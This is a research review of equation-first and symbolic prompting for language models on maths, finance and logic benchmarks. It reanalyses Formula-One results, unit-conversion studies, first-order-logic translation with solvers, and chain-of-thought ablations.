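For GPT-5 alone, the comparison covers 1,916 problems, including proofs. GPT-5 solved 168 problems only with the equation prompt and 144 only with the prose prompt. McNemar's test, a standard test for two methods tried on the same questions, ignores the problems on which the methods agree. If the prompts were equally good, the 312 disagreements should split about evenly. The test measures how far they depart from that:

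χ² = (168 − 144)² / (168 + 144) = 576 / 312 ≈ 1.85

The test statistic is 1.85, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 17% of the time. The net gain of 24 problems, or 1.3 points, is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of about 3, including no effect.

The comparison may also not have been matched, because Nitarach and colleagues seem to have used answers from the full Formula-One prompt, which let the model pick any solving method. GPT-5's net loss of 13 problems out of 400 on IMO-Bench exactly equals its fall from 67.75% with prose to 64.50% with the full prompt. The OlympiadBench results coincide in the same way, as do those of a parallel comparison with code, where a reported gain of 199 problems equals the full prompt's lead over code. If the answers did come from the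 full prompt, the 1.58 points include any effect of letting the model choose a method.

Neither version of this comparison includes FinanceMath, so it can't settle whether the large finance gain is real.

### How much of the finance gain is formatting?

The first figure in their own paper suggests where to look. A question asks for the expected annual return on Australian shares, given an income return of 2.4%, real earnings growth of 5.0%, inflation of 2.3%, and a price-to-earnings ratio that falls from 14.5 to 14.0. The standard formula adds the first three numbers and the percentage change in the ratio:

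2.4 + 5.0 + 2.3 − 3.45 ≈ 6.25%

The model that produced this example, possibly GPT-5, solved the problem correctly with every prompt. It wrote 6.3 after the direct and prose prompts, 6.252 after the code prompt, and 0.063 after the Formula-One prompt. The scorer accepted only 0.063 because it matched the answer key.

Nitarach and colleagues credit the equation step, which led the model to convert the percentages to decimals before calculating. They may be right about this question, but the finance prompts also gave different instructions about the answer. All of them asked for three decimal places, but only Formula-One added a strict "output contract" that dictated the exact wording of the last line. Under either explanation, the extra mark in this example did not come from choosing a better equation or evaluating it more accurately.

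Formatting could plausibly explain much of the rest, given the pattern of scores. GPT-5 scored 26.0% on FinanceMath with the direct prompt, 42.5% with the prose prompt and 64.0% with Formula-One, although it used a similar amount of working each time (2,000 to 2,271 tokens). On OlympiadBench mathematics problems with definite answers, its scores with the same three prompts differed by at most 1.4 points. It seems unlikely that a strong reasoning model would lose 38 points on finance questions because the prompt didn't tell it to write equations. The gains over the prose prompt also vary widely between models: 26 points for the larger Qwen3, 21.5 for GPT-5 and 16 for DeepSeek, but 2.5 for the smaller Qwen3 and 0.5 for Gemini.

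Strict scoring can produce gaps of this size. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), a small Qwen model scored 34.7% on 1,000 questions in scientific notation under strict scoring. The same answers scored 98.5% after a fixed rewriting rule recovered their values.

The gain may also come from running code. By a rough automatic classification, GPT-5 solved 92% of the finance questions with code when it used Formula-One, whereas the prose prompt gave it no calculator. GPT-5's gain is 21.5 points over the prose prompt but 10 over the code prompt, and the average gain for all five models drops from 13.3 points to 4.3 when the comparison is with the code prompt. Code can't explain the larger Qwen3's gain, since none of its Formula-One answers to the finance questions were classified as code.

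We can't tell from the published figures how much of the 13.3 points is due to formatting. Nitarach and colleagues rechecked the finance answers after rounding to three decimals, but rounding doesn't turn 6.3 into 0.063. They could find out by regrading the existing answers and accepting any off by exactly a factor of 100, or by giving every prompt the same instruction about the last line.

### Formulate-and-Solve

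Kao, Wang and Hsieh introduced an equation-first prompt called Formulate-and-Solve in 2024 for algebra problems with several unknowns. The prompt contains instructions to turn the problem into a system of equations over named variables and then solve the system algebraically. It doesn't include a list of methods to choose from. Nitarach and colleagues wrote their own version of Formulate-and-Solve and compared that version with Formula-One.

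| Problems | Model | Formulate-and-Solve, % | Formula-One, % | Solved by only one method, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceMath | GPT-5 | 64.0 | 64.0 | 11.0 |
| FinanceMath | Qwen3-30B | 51.5 | 56.0 | 14.5 |
| OlympiadBench mathematics | GPT-5 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 7.6 |
| OlympiadBench mathematics | Qwen3-30B | 78.6 | 78.6 | 15.7 |

This is nearly a tie. They argue that the methods still differ in kind because each solves problems that the other misses. That would be more convincing if they had run one prompt twice to measure how often its results change between runs. Another experiment, in which they added a checking step to the equation prompt for GPT-5 on FinanceMath, gives some idea. The step never changed an equation, but 17 of the 200 results (8.5%) changed from right to wrong or the reverse, not far below the 11% in the first row of the table.

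Offering a choice of solution formats seems to add little. One experiment, on three models set to their maximum reasoning effort, compared plain Formula Prompting with versions that required prose or code after the equations. The plain version was best or tied for best in 9 of 12 combinations of model and problem set. Requiring code lowered DeepSeek's score on FinanceMath from 60.5% to 41.5%. Because all three versions include the equation step, the experiment shows only that the instructions after the equations matter little or do harm. Showing that the equation step helps would require a fourth version without it.

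In the main trial, DeepSeek wrote only about 600 tokens per finance question and scored 44.0% with Formula-One. At maximum effort, it scored 60.5% with the plain equation prompt. The 16.5-point rise probably came more from the extra reasoning than from the small change in wording.

### Where the wrong answers came from

In the failure analysis mentioned earlier, 73.3% of wrong answers came after a correct equation. In another 25.6%, the model wrote a wrong equation and followed it. In the one remaining case, the three AI judges decided that the model had recovered from a wrong equation, although its final answer was still marked wrong.

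The percentages describe only the failures, so they don't give the share of all equations that were correct. Also, 28 of the 88 failures were proofs, which may involve no arithmetic. These results therefore don't establish that models are good at set-up and bad at arithmetic.

The models rarely correct their wrong equations. In the GPT-5 experiment, the checking step instructed the model to reread the problem and revise any equation that didn't fit. In all 200 answers, the model wrote that the equations were verified, without revising any. Accuracy went from 64.0% to 64.5%, and the replies were 29% longer.

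A check that doesn't start from the equations may work better. Piehl, Wilson and colleagues tested one in *Solving Math Word Problems Using Estimation Verification and Equation Generation* (2025). They had GPT-3.5-turbo write equations for an external program to solve, then asked it separately for a rough estimate of the answer. If the two differed by more than 40 to 50%, the model tried the problem again with the estimate as a hint. This raised accuracy by 8 to 13 points on three sets of word problems. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts, and GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model that makes more errors for a check to catch.

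### Sorting words with equations

Nitarach and colleagues tested Formula-One outside mathematics by having models alphabetize 250 lists of words. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 96.0% with the prose prompt to 46.8% with Formula-One, and Gemini's fell from 98.4% to 56.0%. Qwen3-30B's fell less, from 93.2% to 88.4%.

GPT-5 followed the instruction literally. It defined index variables for the words, wrote the sorted list as a permutation in mathematical notation, and "solved" for the permutation. According to Nitarach and colleagues, this caused consistent errors in the answer format but only occasional sorting mistakes, so the collapse doesn't mean that GPT-5 was unable to sort half the lists. The prompt changed the form of the answer, as it did on FinanceMath, but here the change lowered the score.

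They suggest that Qwen3 coped better because its long internal reasoning let it override an unsuitable instruction. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models too, so that can't be the whole explanation. An equation-first prompt suits questions that have equations, and a developer who adds it to every question will lose accuracy on some of them.

### Counting equations in training text

Nitarach and colleagues suspected that asking for equations might help because models have seen many equations in training and ordinary prompts don't make full use of that training. They searched 81.7 trillion tokens of web text for phrases typical of each style. In the curated part of that text, they counted 69.6 million matches for equation language, 18.4 million for step-by-step language and 0.6 million for code. Equation language was 121 times as common as code and almost four times as common as step-by-step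 language.

These ratios depend heavily on what counts as a match. The equation list includes typesetting commands, and the command for a fraction alone accounts for 23.9 million matches, though a page can contain a fraction without showing anyone set up and solve an equation. The code list includes phrases such as "write Python code to solve", but the totals leave out the import lines that begin many programs. A recount in an appendix, using a smaller set of phrases, gives 10.8 million matches for equations, 18.8 million for step-by-step language and 1.2 million for code. By that count, equation language is only nine times as common as code and is less common than step-by-step language.

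Even a reliable count of how often each format appears in training text would show only a correlation with performance, as the paper acknowledges. To show that exposure to equations causes the benefit, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer equations and then compare the prompts. The counts also come from public web collections, which may differ from the private training data of GPT-5 or Gemini. Within the trial, frequency predicted performance poorly. Step-by-step language was about 30 times as common as code in the main count, yet the code prompt beat the prose prompt by 9 points on FinanceMath.

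### Unit conversion

Problems with formulas often mix units, and a model that can state the right formula may still combine feet with inches. Wei and colleagues give an example from PaLM, a family of Google models from 2022. The problem is to find how many 6-inch pieces Tracy gets from a 4-foot wire. The version with 62 billion parameters wrote 4 × 6 = 24. The version with 540 billion converted the length to inches (4 × 12 = 48) and then divided (48 / 6 = 8).

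The smaller model's multiplication was correct. It made a set-up error, or really two, since it skipped the conversion and multiplied where it should have divided. Writing the units could in principle expose both mistakes. Feet times inches gives an area, which can't be a number of pieces. If the model had divided without converting, it would have got 4 ft / 6 in, with two different units still in the fraction. In the correct solution, the units cancel:

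4 ft × 12 in/ft = 48 in; 48 in ÷ 6 in per piece = 8 pieces

The same check works on the pump problem, where multiplying 2.5 litres per minute by 90 seconds leaves minutes and seconds uncancelled. But a unit label helps only if the model uses it in the next step. Both PaLM models received the same kind of prompt, so the example shows the larger model converting units without a special instruction. It doesn't show that an instruction to write units would have prevented the smaller model's error.

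*FormulaReasoning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is a larger collection of such problems, with 5,420 questions from Chinese junior high school physics examinations and 272 formulas between them. The worked solutions carry units through each step. For example, the heat that 50 kg of water absorbs as it warms by 40 °C is written as 50 kg × 4.2 × 10³ J/(kg·°C) × 40 °C = 8,400,000 J. Li and colleagues had a language model tidy up the original solutions and told it to show the steps of every unit conversion.

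The best model tested, GLM-4-plus, got 84.2% right after seeing five worked examples, and GPT-4o got 74.9%. High school students averaged 92.0%. Part of the difficulty for weaker models was finding the right formula. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 42.0% to 53.0% on one half of the test when the prompt included five formulas picked by a search program, but GLM-4-flash, a stronger model, did not improve. In a sample of 50 errors by GPT-3.5-turbo, 38% came from a wrong or missing formula and 62% from calculation. The calculation errors include both arithmetic slips and unit errors, such as failing to convert litres of gas into cubic metres, so the sample doesn't show how common unit errors were.

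*Same Quantity, Different Answer* reports that a Mistral model got 69.9% of 1,000 unit-conversion questions right, and that 265 of its 301 errors were off by a factor of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000. This pattern would result if the model had the right digits but attached them to the wrong unit, for instance by giving a number of centimetres as metres. The example prompt asked for a number and a unit, so asking for a unit evidently doesn't guarantee that the number will match it.

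Models also appear not to convert units exactly when they answer without written working. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The models did well when the lengths were far apart and much worse when they were close. The study tested two crude cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. In the example, these cues conflict, since 110 is larger than 1.2 but a metre is larger than a centimetre. For nearly equal lengths, the two cues explained 76% of the variation in one 4-billion-parameter model's preferences. The true difference between the lengths explained 2%, partly because it hardly varies among nearly equal lengths.

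This is a good reason to write the conversion down. Once the text contains "1.2 m = 120 cm", the model only has to compare 110 with 120. But Sasaki and colleagues didn't test whether writing it down improved the answers.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) come closest to testing written units. They gave 13 models the beginning of a correct GSM8K solution and asked them to finish it. In one condition they changed the units without introducing an error, so that 8 jogs of 30 minutes came to 14,400 seconds instead of 240 minutes. Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2%. Ministral 3B lost 33 points, GPT-4o-mini 20, GPT-5.2 8 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 2. With 100 problems per condition, only the two largest losses were significant even at the 10% level.

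Aravindan and Kejriwal warn that some questions don't specify a unit for the answer. If a question asks how long a job takes, a model that answers correctly in seconds is marked wrong if the answer key is in minutes. Some of the loss in accuracy may therefore be another effect of answer format. Because both versions of the working include units, the experiment measures the effect of changing a unit partway through, not the effect of writing units at all.

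None of these studies isolates the benefit of writing units, and it's hard to find one that does. Chunked Symbolism requires unit labels, but also variables, equations and brevity. A proper test would keep the equations and conversion factors fixed and remove only the labels, comparing "2.5 L/min × 1.5 min = 3.75 L" with "2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75". A third version could keep the labels but omit the line that converts 90 seconds to 1.5 minutes, to show whether any benefit comes from the labels or from writing out the converted number.

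## Trials of symbolic notation on logic problems

A word problem about a pump is easy to write as an equation because it already contains its numbers and units. Logic problems mostly come as ordinary sentences, which a model has to translate before it can reason in symbols. In trials, symbolic notation has raised accuracy on puzzles with simple, uniform sentences and long chains of deduction, but has often lowered it on problems in more natural English. The Sketch-of-Thought trial barely tested symbolic notation on logic problems, because its router assigned nearly all of them to a notation of keywords and arrows.

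### A syllogism in symbols

Many of these trials use first-order logic, a notation that writes a property as a predicate, such as Paper(x) for "x is paper". One of the prompts in *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) includes the premises that all paper is woodware and all woodware is dispensable. It follows that all paper is dispensable. In symbols, the two premises and the conclusion are:

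- ∀x (Paper(x) → Woodware(x))
- ∀x (Woodware(x) → Dispensable(x))
- ∀x (Paper(x) → Dispensable(x))

The sign ∀ means "for every" and → means "if … then". Set-up means writing the premises correctly, and execution means deriving the conclusion. Execution requires no knowledge of paper or wood, because a program can do it just by joining the arrows.

### Where translation loses meaning

A sentence's wording doesn't always show which quantifier it needs. "A turtle has a shell and can swim" is about every turtle, so it becomes ∀x (Turtle(x) → Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x)), where ∧ means "and". "A child plays with a toy in a playground" also begins with "a" but is about one particular child, so it needs ∃, "there is". *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) takes both examples from an earlier benchmark, whose guidelines accept ∃ for the turtle sentence,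 although that version means only that at least one turtle has a shell and can swim.

Connecting words such as "either … or" also cause trouble. Suppose we add that all dispensable things are environment-friendly, and that a worksheet is either paper or environment-friendly. If "either … or" means exactly one of the two, the worksheet can't be paper, because paper would be environment-friendly as well. If it means at least one, the premises don't determine whether it is paper.

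"Unless" is ambiguous in a similar way. "The alarm sounds unless someone enters the code" means the alarm sounds if nobody enters the code. Most people would also expect silence if somebody does, but the usual textbook translation leaves that out. Among the errors models actually make, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists translating "or" as "and", and *NL2LOGIC* (2026) mentions mistakes with words that have a hidden negation, such as "unable" and "unaware".

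Translation can also omit facts that nobody thinks to state. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, if a model writes CuteDog(x) in one formula and Dog(x) in another, a solver can't infer that a cute dog is a dog, so it returns "uncertain" for a question any reader could answer.

*LOGICPO* (2025) counts such errors for a GPT-3.5 system on FOLIO, a set of problems that experts wrote in natural English about real-world subjects. Invalid syntax affected 84 problems, mistakes about stated information 20, and missing background facts 18. Syntax errors are easy to detect because the solver rejects the formula, but a grammatical formula with the wrong meaning still produces an answer, which looks no different from a correct one.

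Brunello and colleagues separate choosing the predicates from writing the formula. When they supplied the predicates and used a solver to check whether each formula was equivalent to the correct one, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini and two Qwen3 models translated single sentences well. This suggests that much of the difficulty lies in choosing a vocabulary and keeping it consistent across a whole problem, which the test did not require.

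### Two systems from 2023 and 2024

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) has the model translate the problem into formulas and leaves the derivation to a conventional program, such as a theorem prover. A last step matches the result to an answer option. If the program rejects the formulas, Logic-LM uses the model's prose answer instead.

Symbolic Chain-of-Thought, from *Faithful Logical Reasoning via Symbolic Chain-of-Thought* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2024), uses the same language model for every step, with no outside solver. The model translates the problem into formulas, plans a solution, carries it out using rules of logic, and then checks both the translation and the reasoning. The method keeps the original sentences next to the formulas, so a detail lost in translation is still available.

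In one problem, a six-way tie on a golf leaderboard includes someone from Belgium, and the question is whether Descampe, a Belgian on the leaderboard, is in the tie. When the model reasoned in prose, it concluded that she was. When it used symbolic notation, it wrote ∃x (Tie(x, sixWay) ∧ From(x, Belgium)), which means that at least one Belgian is in the tie but doesn't identify which one, and it correctly answered that the premises don't settle the question.

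The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. PrOntoQA and ProofWriter contain mostly machine-made problems that need up to five steps of deduction. LogicalDeduction problems involve putting objects in order, and AR-LSAT problems come from the American law school admission test.

| Dataset | Direct, % | Prose, % | Logic-LM, % | Symbolic Chain-of-Thought, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA | 77.4 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 99.6 |
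| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 68.1 | 79.7 | 82.5 |
| FOLIO | 69.1 | 70.6 | 78.9 | 83.3 |
| LogicalDeduction | 71.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 | 93.0 |
| AR-LSAT | 33.3 | 35.1 | 43.0 | 43.9 |

On PrOntoQA, all of GPT-4's formulas ran in the solver, yet 16.8% of the answers were wrong. A solver doesn't make deduction errors, so the most likely cause is that some formulas were grammatical but didn't match the problem. On AR-LSAT, only 32.6% of the formulas ran, so about two thirds of the answers credited to Logic-LM were produced in prose, without the solver.

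Pan and colleagues also sent the solver's error messages back to the model for another try. On FOLIO, this raised the share of formulas the solver could run from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on those formulas fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. An error message can help the model fix a formula's syntax, but it doesn't show whether the formula means the same as the original sentence.

Symbolic Chain-of-Thought has the highest score in every row, but its lead on AR-LSAT is doubtful because an ablation chart in the same paper shows 41.3% instead of 43.9%. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it scored 57.8% on FOLIO, about the same as prose (57.4%) and below Logic-LM (62.7%).

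It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the symbols. In the ablation, translation alone raised GPT-4's average from 60.8% to 67.1%. Adding planning and solving raised it to 77.5%, and adding checking raised it to 79.9%. Two thirds of the gain from translation came from PrOntoQA, and the gain on the other four datasets averaged about 2.6 points. Xu, Fei and colleagues didn't test the planning, solving and checking steps in plain English, so the larger gains may come from splitting the work into stages.

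### Newer tests on open models

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2025), in *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning*, put everything into one prompt. Software splits the problem into numbered premises before the model sees it. The model then keeps a running list of known facts and writes each deduction as a function of certain facts and one numbered rule. The premises stay in English, so the model doesn't have to translate them. The table shows percent accuracy, first with prose and then with this format.

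| Model | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA | LogicalDeduction | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.8 → 68.7 | 74.0 → 89.0 | 58.0 → 59.3 | 56.9 → 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 → 78.7 | 95.8 → 97.2 | 72.7 → 77.3 | 66.7 → 65.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7 → 77.0 | 97.2 → 97.8 | 81.7 → 86.3 | 74.0 → 65.2 |

The gains on ProofWriter are far too large to be chance, though prose was a weak baseline there. Qwen3-8B did slightly better with direct answering (60.0%) than with prose. On FOLIO, only Qwen3-14B's loss is big enough to take seriously, at about two standard errors on 204 questions. Nguyen and colleagues attribute it to the use of background knowledge in prose answers. In a question about the tennis player Djokovic, the prose answer used the fact that he is a famous athlete, which the premises don't state, while the symbolic answer used only the given rules.

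Bansal and colleagues tested five open models, comparing four ways of answering. They used 81 FOLIO problems, each in two versions, one with the original nouns and one with the same logic but implausible nouns. The figures are averages over the five models, calculated from their results.

| Method | Original nouns, % | Swapped nouns, % |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 87.7 | 62.5 |
| Model writes formulas, then answers | 88.1 | 75.3 |
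| Prose chain of thought | 89.9 | 80.2 |
| Model writes formulas, solver answers | 65.4 | 64.0 |

The solver's results were the most consistent because the meanings of the nouns don't affect it, but they were poor because the translations were poor. The model did much better than the solver when it wrote formulas and then answered the question itself, so it must have been using the English sentences as well as its formulas, or hardly using the formulas at all.

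When Bansal and colleagues had the models write a sentence of reasoning before each formula in their translations, the solver's average accuracy on the full FOLIO test rose from 59.0% to 64.6%. Accuracy was still higher with ordinary prose, at 70.1%. The extra sentences didn't help on the 81 original problems.

### Turning symbols into words

*Speak It Out* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tests the opposite approach, Symbol-to-Language conversion, which rewrites symbols as words before the model attempts the problem. In one task, GPT-4 saw a few strings of unclosed brackets with the correct endings and had to complete another string. Its accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% when names such as "open square bracket" replaced the brackets.

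Another task used rows of numbers in which a block moves one, two or three places. GPT-4 scored 59.7% on the plain numbers and 81.6% when a short program described each row in words. When GPT-4 wrote the descriptions itself, it scored 62.2%.

Both kinds of description should have helped if words were simply easier for a model than symbols. The program also merged repeated numbers and counted them, which solved part of the puzzle for the model. A fairer test would give the model the same counts in symbols.

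For the brackets, Wang and colleagues suggest that the words "open" and "close" make the pairs explicit. This may be right, although GPT-4 called the angle brackets "less than" and "greater than". Tokenization could also matter, because it may merge neighbouring brackets into a single token, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

These results are compatible with those for Symbolic Chain-of-Thought. Converting words to symbols, or symbols to words, can help if it makes explicit something the original left implicit, such as the length of a run of zeros or whether a premise is about everyone or only someone. It can hurt if it drops something the model needs.

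### A ceiling on what one prompt can do?

In *Less Is More* (2026), Cázares studies problems already written in symbols. Each has two equations about an operation ⋆, and the task is to decide whether every operation that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, does x ⋆ y = y ⋆ x imply (x ⋆ y) ⋆ z = x ⋆ (y ⋆ z)?

It doesn't, and rock-paper-scissors is a counterexample. Let x ⋆ y be the winner when x plays y, or x itself in a tie. The order of the players doesn't matter, so the first equation holds. But (rock ⋆ paper) ⋆ scissors gives scissors, while rock ⋆ (paper ⋆ scissors) gives rock.

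Cázares wrote more than 40 prompts for a competition on such problems, many of which included rules and tables of counterexamples. On 400 hard problems, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 59.75% without this help and 79.25% with the best prompt. Longer prompts weren't reliably better, and the longest, at 4,878 bytes, scored 54% on a sample of 50. Merging prompts didn't combine their strengths. One prompt got 58% of the true implications and 85% of the false ones right, another got 79% and 65%, and the merged prompt got 71% and 77%.

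The best prompt's gain also failed to carry over to the competition's official test, where the prompt scored 55.5%, slightly below the 56.3% without help. A simpler prompt that had scored 71.8% on the 400 problems scored 65.3% on the official test. Cázares concludes that a single prompt reaches a ceiling of about 71 to 79% for this model, where further gains are unstable.

The evidence for instability is stronger than the evidence for a ceiling at that level. Another competitor's prompt scored 81.3% on the official version of the same problem set, and a third competitor's scored 99.0% on a different set, but each scored close to 50% on the other's set. Many of the comparisons also used 50 problems or fewer, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. Four prompts with a theoretical framework scored 58 to 70%, against 68% without help on the same sample, which is too imprecise a result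 to support the claim that such prompts do harm.

Cázares suggests that the model sorts equations by visible structure instead of deriving the answer. One piece of supporting evidence is a competitor's decision tree, which scored 80.0% on one set of problems using five features, such as the number of variables, and no algebra. This shows that such features can often predict the answers in that set, but not that the model relies on them without being told to. The study also provides little evidence about notation, because its prompts changed the advice but not the equations.

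### Set-up and execution in logic and arithmetic

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, tested GPT-4o on arithmetic and logic problems. The model either reasoned in prose or wrote a program that stated the problem's conditions for a solver. The tests included GSM-Hard (GSM8K with larger numbers), ZebraLogic (puzzles about who lives in which house), and EntailmentBank (drawing conclusions from everyday statements of fact).

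| Problems | Prose, % | Best result with a solver, % |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6 | 87.7 |
| GSM-Hard | 69.1 | 78.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 28.2 | 71.7 |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8 | 27.4 |

The first two rows use much the same stories, so set-up is about equally hard in both. With small numbers, GPT-4o makes few arithmetic mistakes for a solver to prevent, and translation lowers its score by 7 points. With large numbers, the solver's exact arithmetic more than makes up for that loss. Execution is extremely hard in ZebraLogic, since six houses with six features each allow about 10¹⁷ arrangements, but the clues are explicit and easy to translate. EntailmentBank is the reverse, because the reasoning is short but depends on rules that the text doesn't state.

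In both arithmetic and logic, symbols help most with execution, especially when another program does the executing. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that written steps helped models much more with evaluating an expression than with finding it. The two subjects differ more in set-up. A school arithmetic problem usually involves only a few numbers and four operations, and Pan and colleagues give this as a reason why mathematics is often easier to translate than logic. Symbols sometimes help with set-up in logic by forcing a choice between "every" and "some", as in the Descampe example, but none of these trials measures that benefit separately.

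Even when a solver can find a puzzle's answer, success depends on how the model sets up the puzzle. GPT-4o's Python programs solved 38.1% of the ZebraLogic puzzles without an example in the prompt, and 71.7% with one example that translated a puzzle sentence by sentence.

The two skills are harder to separate in reasoning models. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, told three of these models to write a program that would solve each scheduling, planning or logic problem, rather than solve it themselves. In 85% of 2,000 attempts, the models' reasoning included work on the solution anyway, which took up 24% of all the reasoning tokens. Most of the programs computed the answer again, but 9% reused all or part of what the model had already worked out. A correct output from such a program may be weak evidence that the model translated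 the problem correctly.

Firmer instructions not to solve the problem reduced this behaviour by only about a quarter. Replacing the problem's values with placeholders, which the program filled in when it ran, reduced it by 97% without lowering accuracy. At least on these problems, the models could write a working program without first finding the answer.

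## Ablation experiments: which part of the written working raises accuracy

A formula-style prompt adds equations, removes words, shortens the answer and often comes with its own exemplars, so you can't tell from a benchmark score which change mattered. Ablation experiments remove or replace one of these at a time. Most of those on arithmetic date from 2022 to 2024 and use models much weaker than today's. In those models, accuracy rose mainly when intermediate results came before the answer. A single equation for the whole problem was a poor substitute on multi-step problems, partly because the models needed words to find the right equation.

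### Three substitutes for prose

Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars with prose working and tested three altered versions. One replaced the working with a single equation for the whole problem. Another replaced it with a row of dots, one for each character of that equation, so that the model ran extra forward passes without writing anything meaningful. The third put the prose working after the answer. The table shows the results for LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, on GSM8K, SVAMP, MAWPS and another set of school word problems, ASDiv.

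| Exemplars | GSM8K, % | SVAMP, % | ASDiv, % | MAWPS, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Prose, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| One equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then prose | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

Putting the working after the answer removed nearly all of the benefit of including it. A model writes from left to right, so its answer can't depend on steps it hasn't written yet. The exemplars still contained a full solution to every problem, so if they helped only by activating relevant mathematical knowledge, they should have helped in this order too.

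The dots did no better than direct answering. Wei and colleagues conclude that extra computation doesn't by itself explain why a chain of thought works. Their test was slightly biased against that explanation, because a short equation has fewer characters than a prose solution has tokens, so the dots gave the model fewer extra passes than a prose solution would. Nobody had trained LaMDA to use dots, either.

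The contrast is sharper on a coin-flip task, where a chain of thought helps more. The model must say whether a coin is still heads up after two people have each either flipped it or left it alone. LaMDA scored 49.0% with direct answering, 50.7% with dots and 50.2% with working after the answer, all close to the 50% expected from guessing. With prose working before the answer, it scored 99.6%.

Wei and colleagues describe the same pattern on GSM8K for the larger PaLM 540B, but they show those results only in a bar chart without numbers. They give exact scores for a test in which PaLM had to list a robot's actions in response to each of 120 requests. It scored 80.8% with direct answering, 74.2% with dots, 83.3% with late working and 91.7% with prose first. With so few requests, the differences among the first three scores may be due to chance.

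### One equation for the whole problem

The single equation gave 89% of the benefit that prose gave on ASDiv, 78% on SVAMP and 47% on MAWPS, but none on GSM8K. Many problems in the first three sets take only one or two steps, and their equations follow the story closely. In one MAWPS problem, a cafeteria orders 42 red apples and 7 green ones, but only 9 students want fruit. The number left over is 42 + 7 − 9, with the numbers in the same order as in the text.

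GSM8K problems are less direct. In one, Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes, scoring 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. The right equation is 4 + 4 × 1.25 = 9. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. It made a set-up error by taking a quarter of the minutes instead of adding a quarter to the points. It also made an execution error, since 4 + 20 × 0.25 equals 9, coincidentally the correct answer. With prose working, LaMDA found that Mike scored 4 × 1.25 = 5 points in the second half, then gave the total as 9.

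Wei and colleagues believe that GSM8K questions are too complicated for the model to translate into one equation. That is probably part of the explanation, but their prompt also left out the intermediate results, so even with the right equation, LaMDA would have had to evaluate several operations without writing anything down. Running the equations through a calculator would separate the two difficulties, but Wei and colleagues report a calculator test only for full chains of thought.

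*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) provides better evidence of a set-up problem. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 10.1% on GSM8K with direct answering, 27.4% with prose and equations, and 10.0% when the exemplars contained only one equation, such as 5 + (2 × 2) = 9. The paper also includes some of the problems that the model solved only with the full working.

- A crocodile grows 8 inches in 4 years, and the question is how much it will grow in 13. The model wrote 8 × 13 = 104 instead of finding the yearly growth first.
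- A shop has 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds, and the question is how many legs they have in total. The model wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17.

In both answers, the arithmetic is correct but the equations are wrong. The question about legs also requires knowing that dogs and cats have four legs and birds have two, which it doesn't state. When the model wrote prose, it stated the number of legs for each animal and then multiplied. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh argue that supplying such unstated facts is one of the main ways words help. They picked these examples to illustrate the point, so the examples don't show how common such errors were.

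### A chain of small equations

The failure of a single equation is weak evidence against Chunked Symbolism, which has the model write one computation per line. For the ping-pong problem, the model might write "second = 4 × 1.25 = 5; total = 4 + 5 = 9". It writes down the intermediate result, 5, before using it to compute the total.

Wei and colleagues came close to testing this with a set of concise exemplars, though these still contained some words. A typical one reads "5*4 = 20 new computers were added", followed by a similar line for the total. LaMDA scored 11.1% on GSM8K with these exemplars, about twice its score with a single equation but below its 14.3% with ordinary prose. On the three easier problem sets, it scored 1 to 2 points higher with concise working than with prose.

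*Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning* (Ye, Iyer and colleagues, 2022) tested exemplars with different parts of the working removed. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and the question is how many remain after they eat 35. The exemplar without prose reads "32+42=74, 74-35=39". Another kept the prose and both equations but left a blank wherever 74 should have appeared. A third removed the equations and kept the sentences, with blanks in place of the quantities. The table gives GSM8K scores for OPT, an open model from Meta, and three versions of GPT-3. The two versions with "text" in their names had extra training in following instructions.

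| Exemplars | OPT, % | davinci, % | text-davinci-001, % | text-davinci-002, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 5.5 | 7.5 | 11.0 | 26.5 |
| Prose and equations | 32.5 | 26.0 | 25.0 | 57.5 |
| Equations without prose | 8.0 | 19.5 | 14.5 | 45.5 |
| Prose and equations, intermediate results blank | 19.0 | 21.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
| Prose without equations, results blank | 10.0 | 16.0 | 11.5 | 27.5 |
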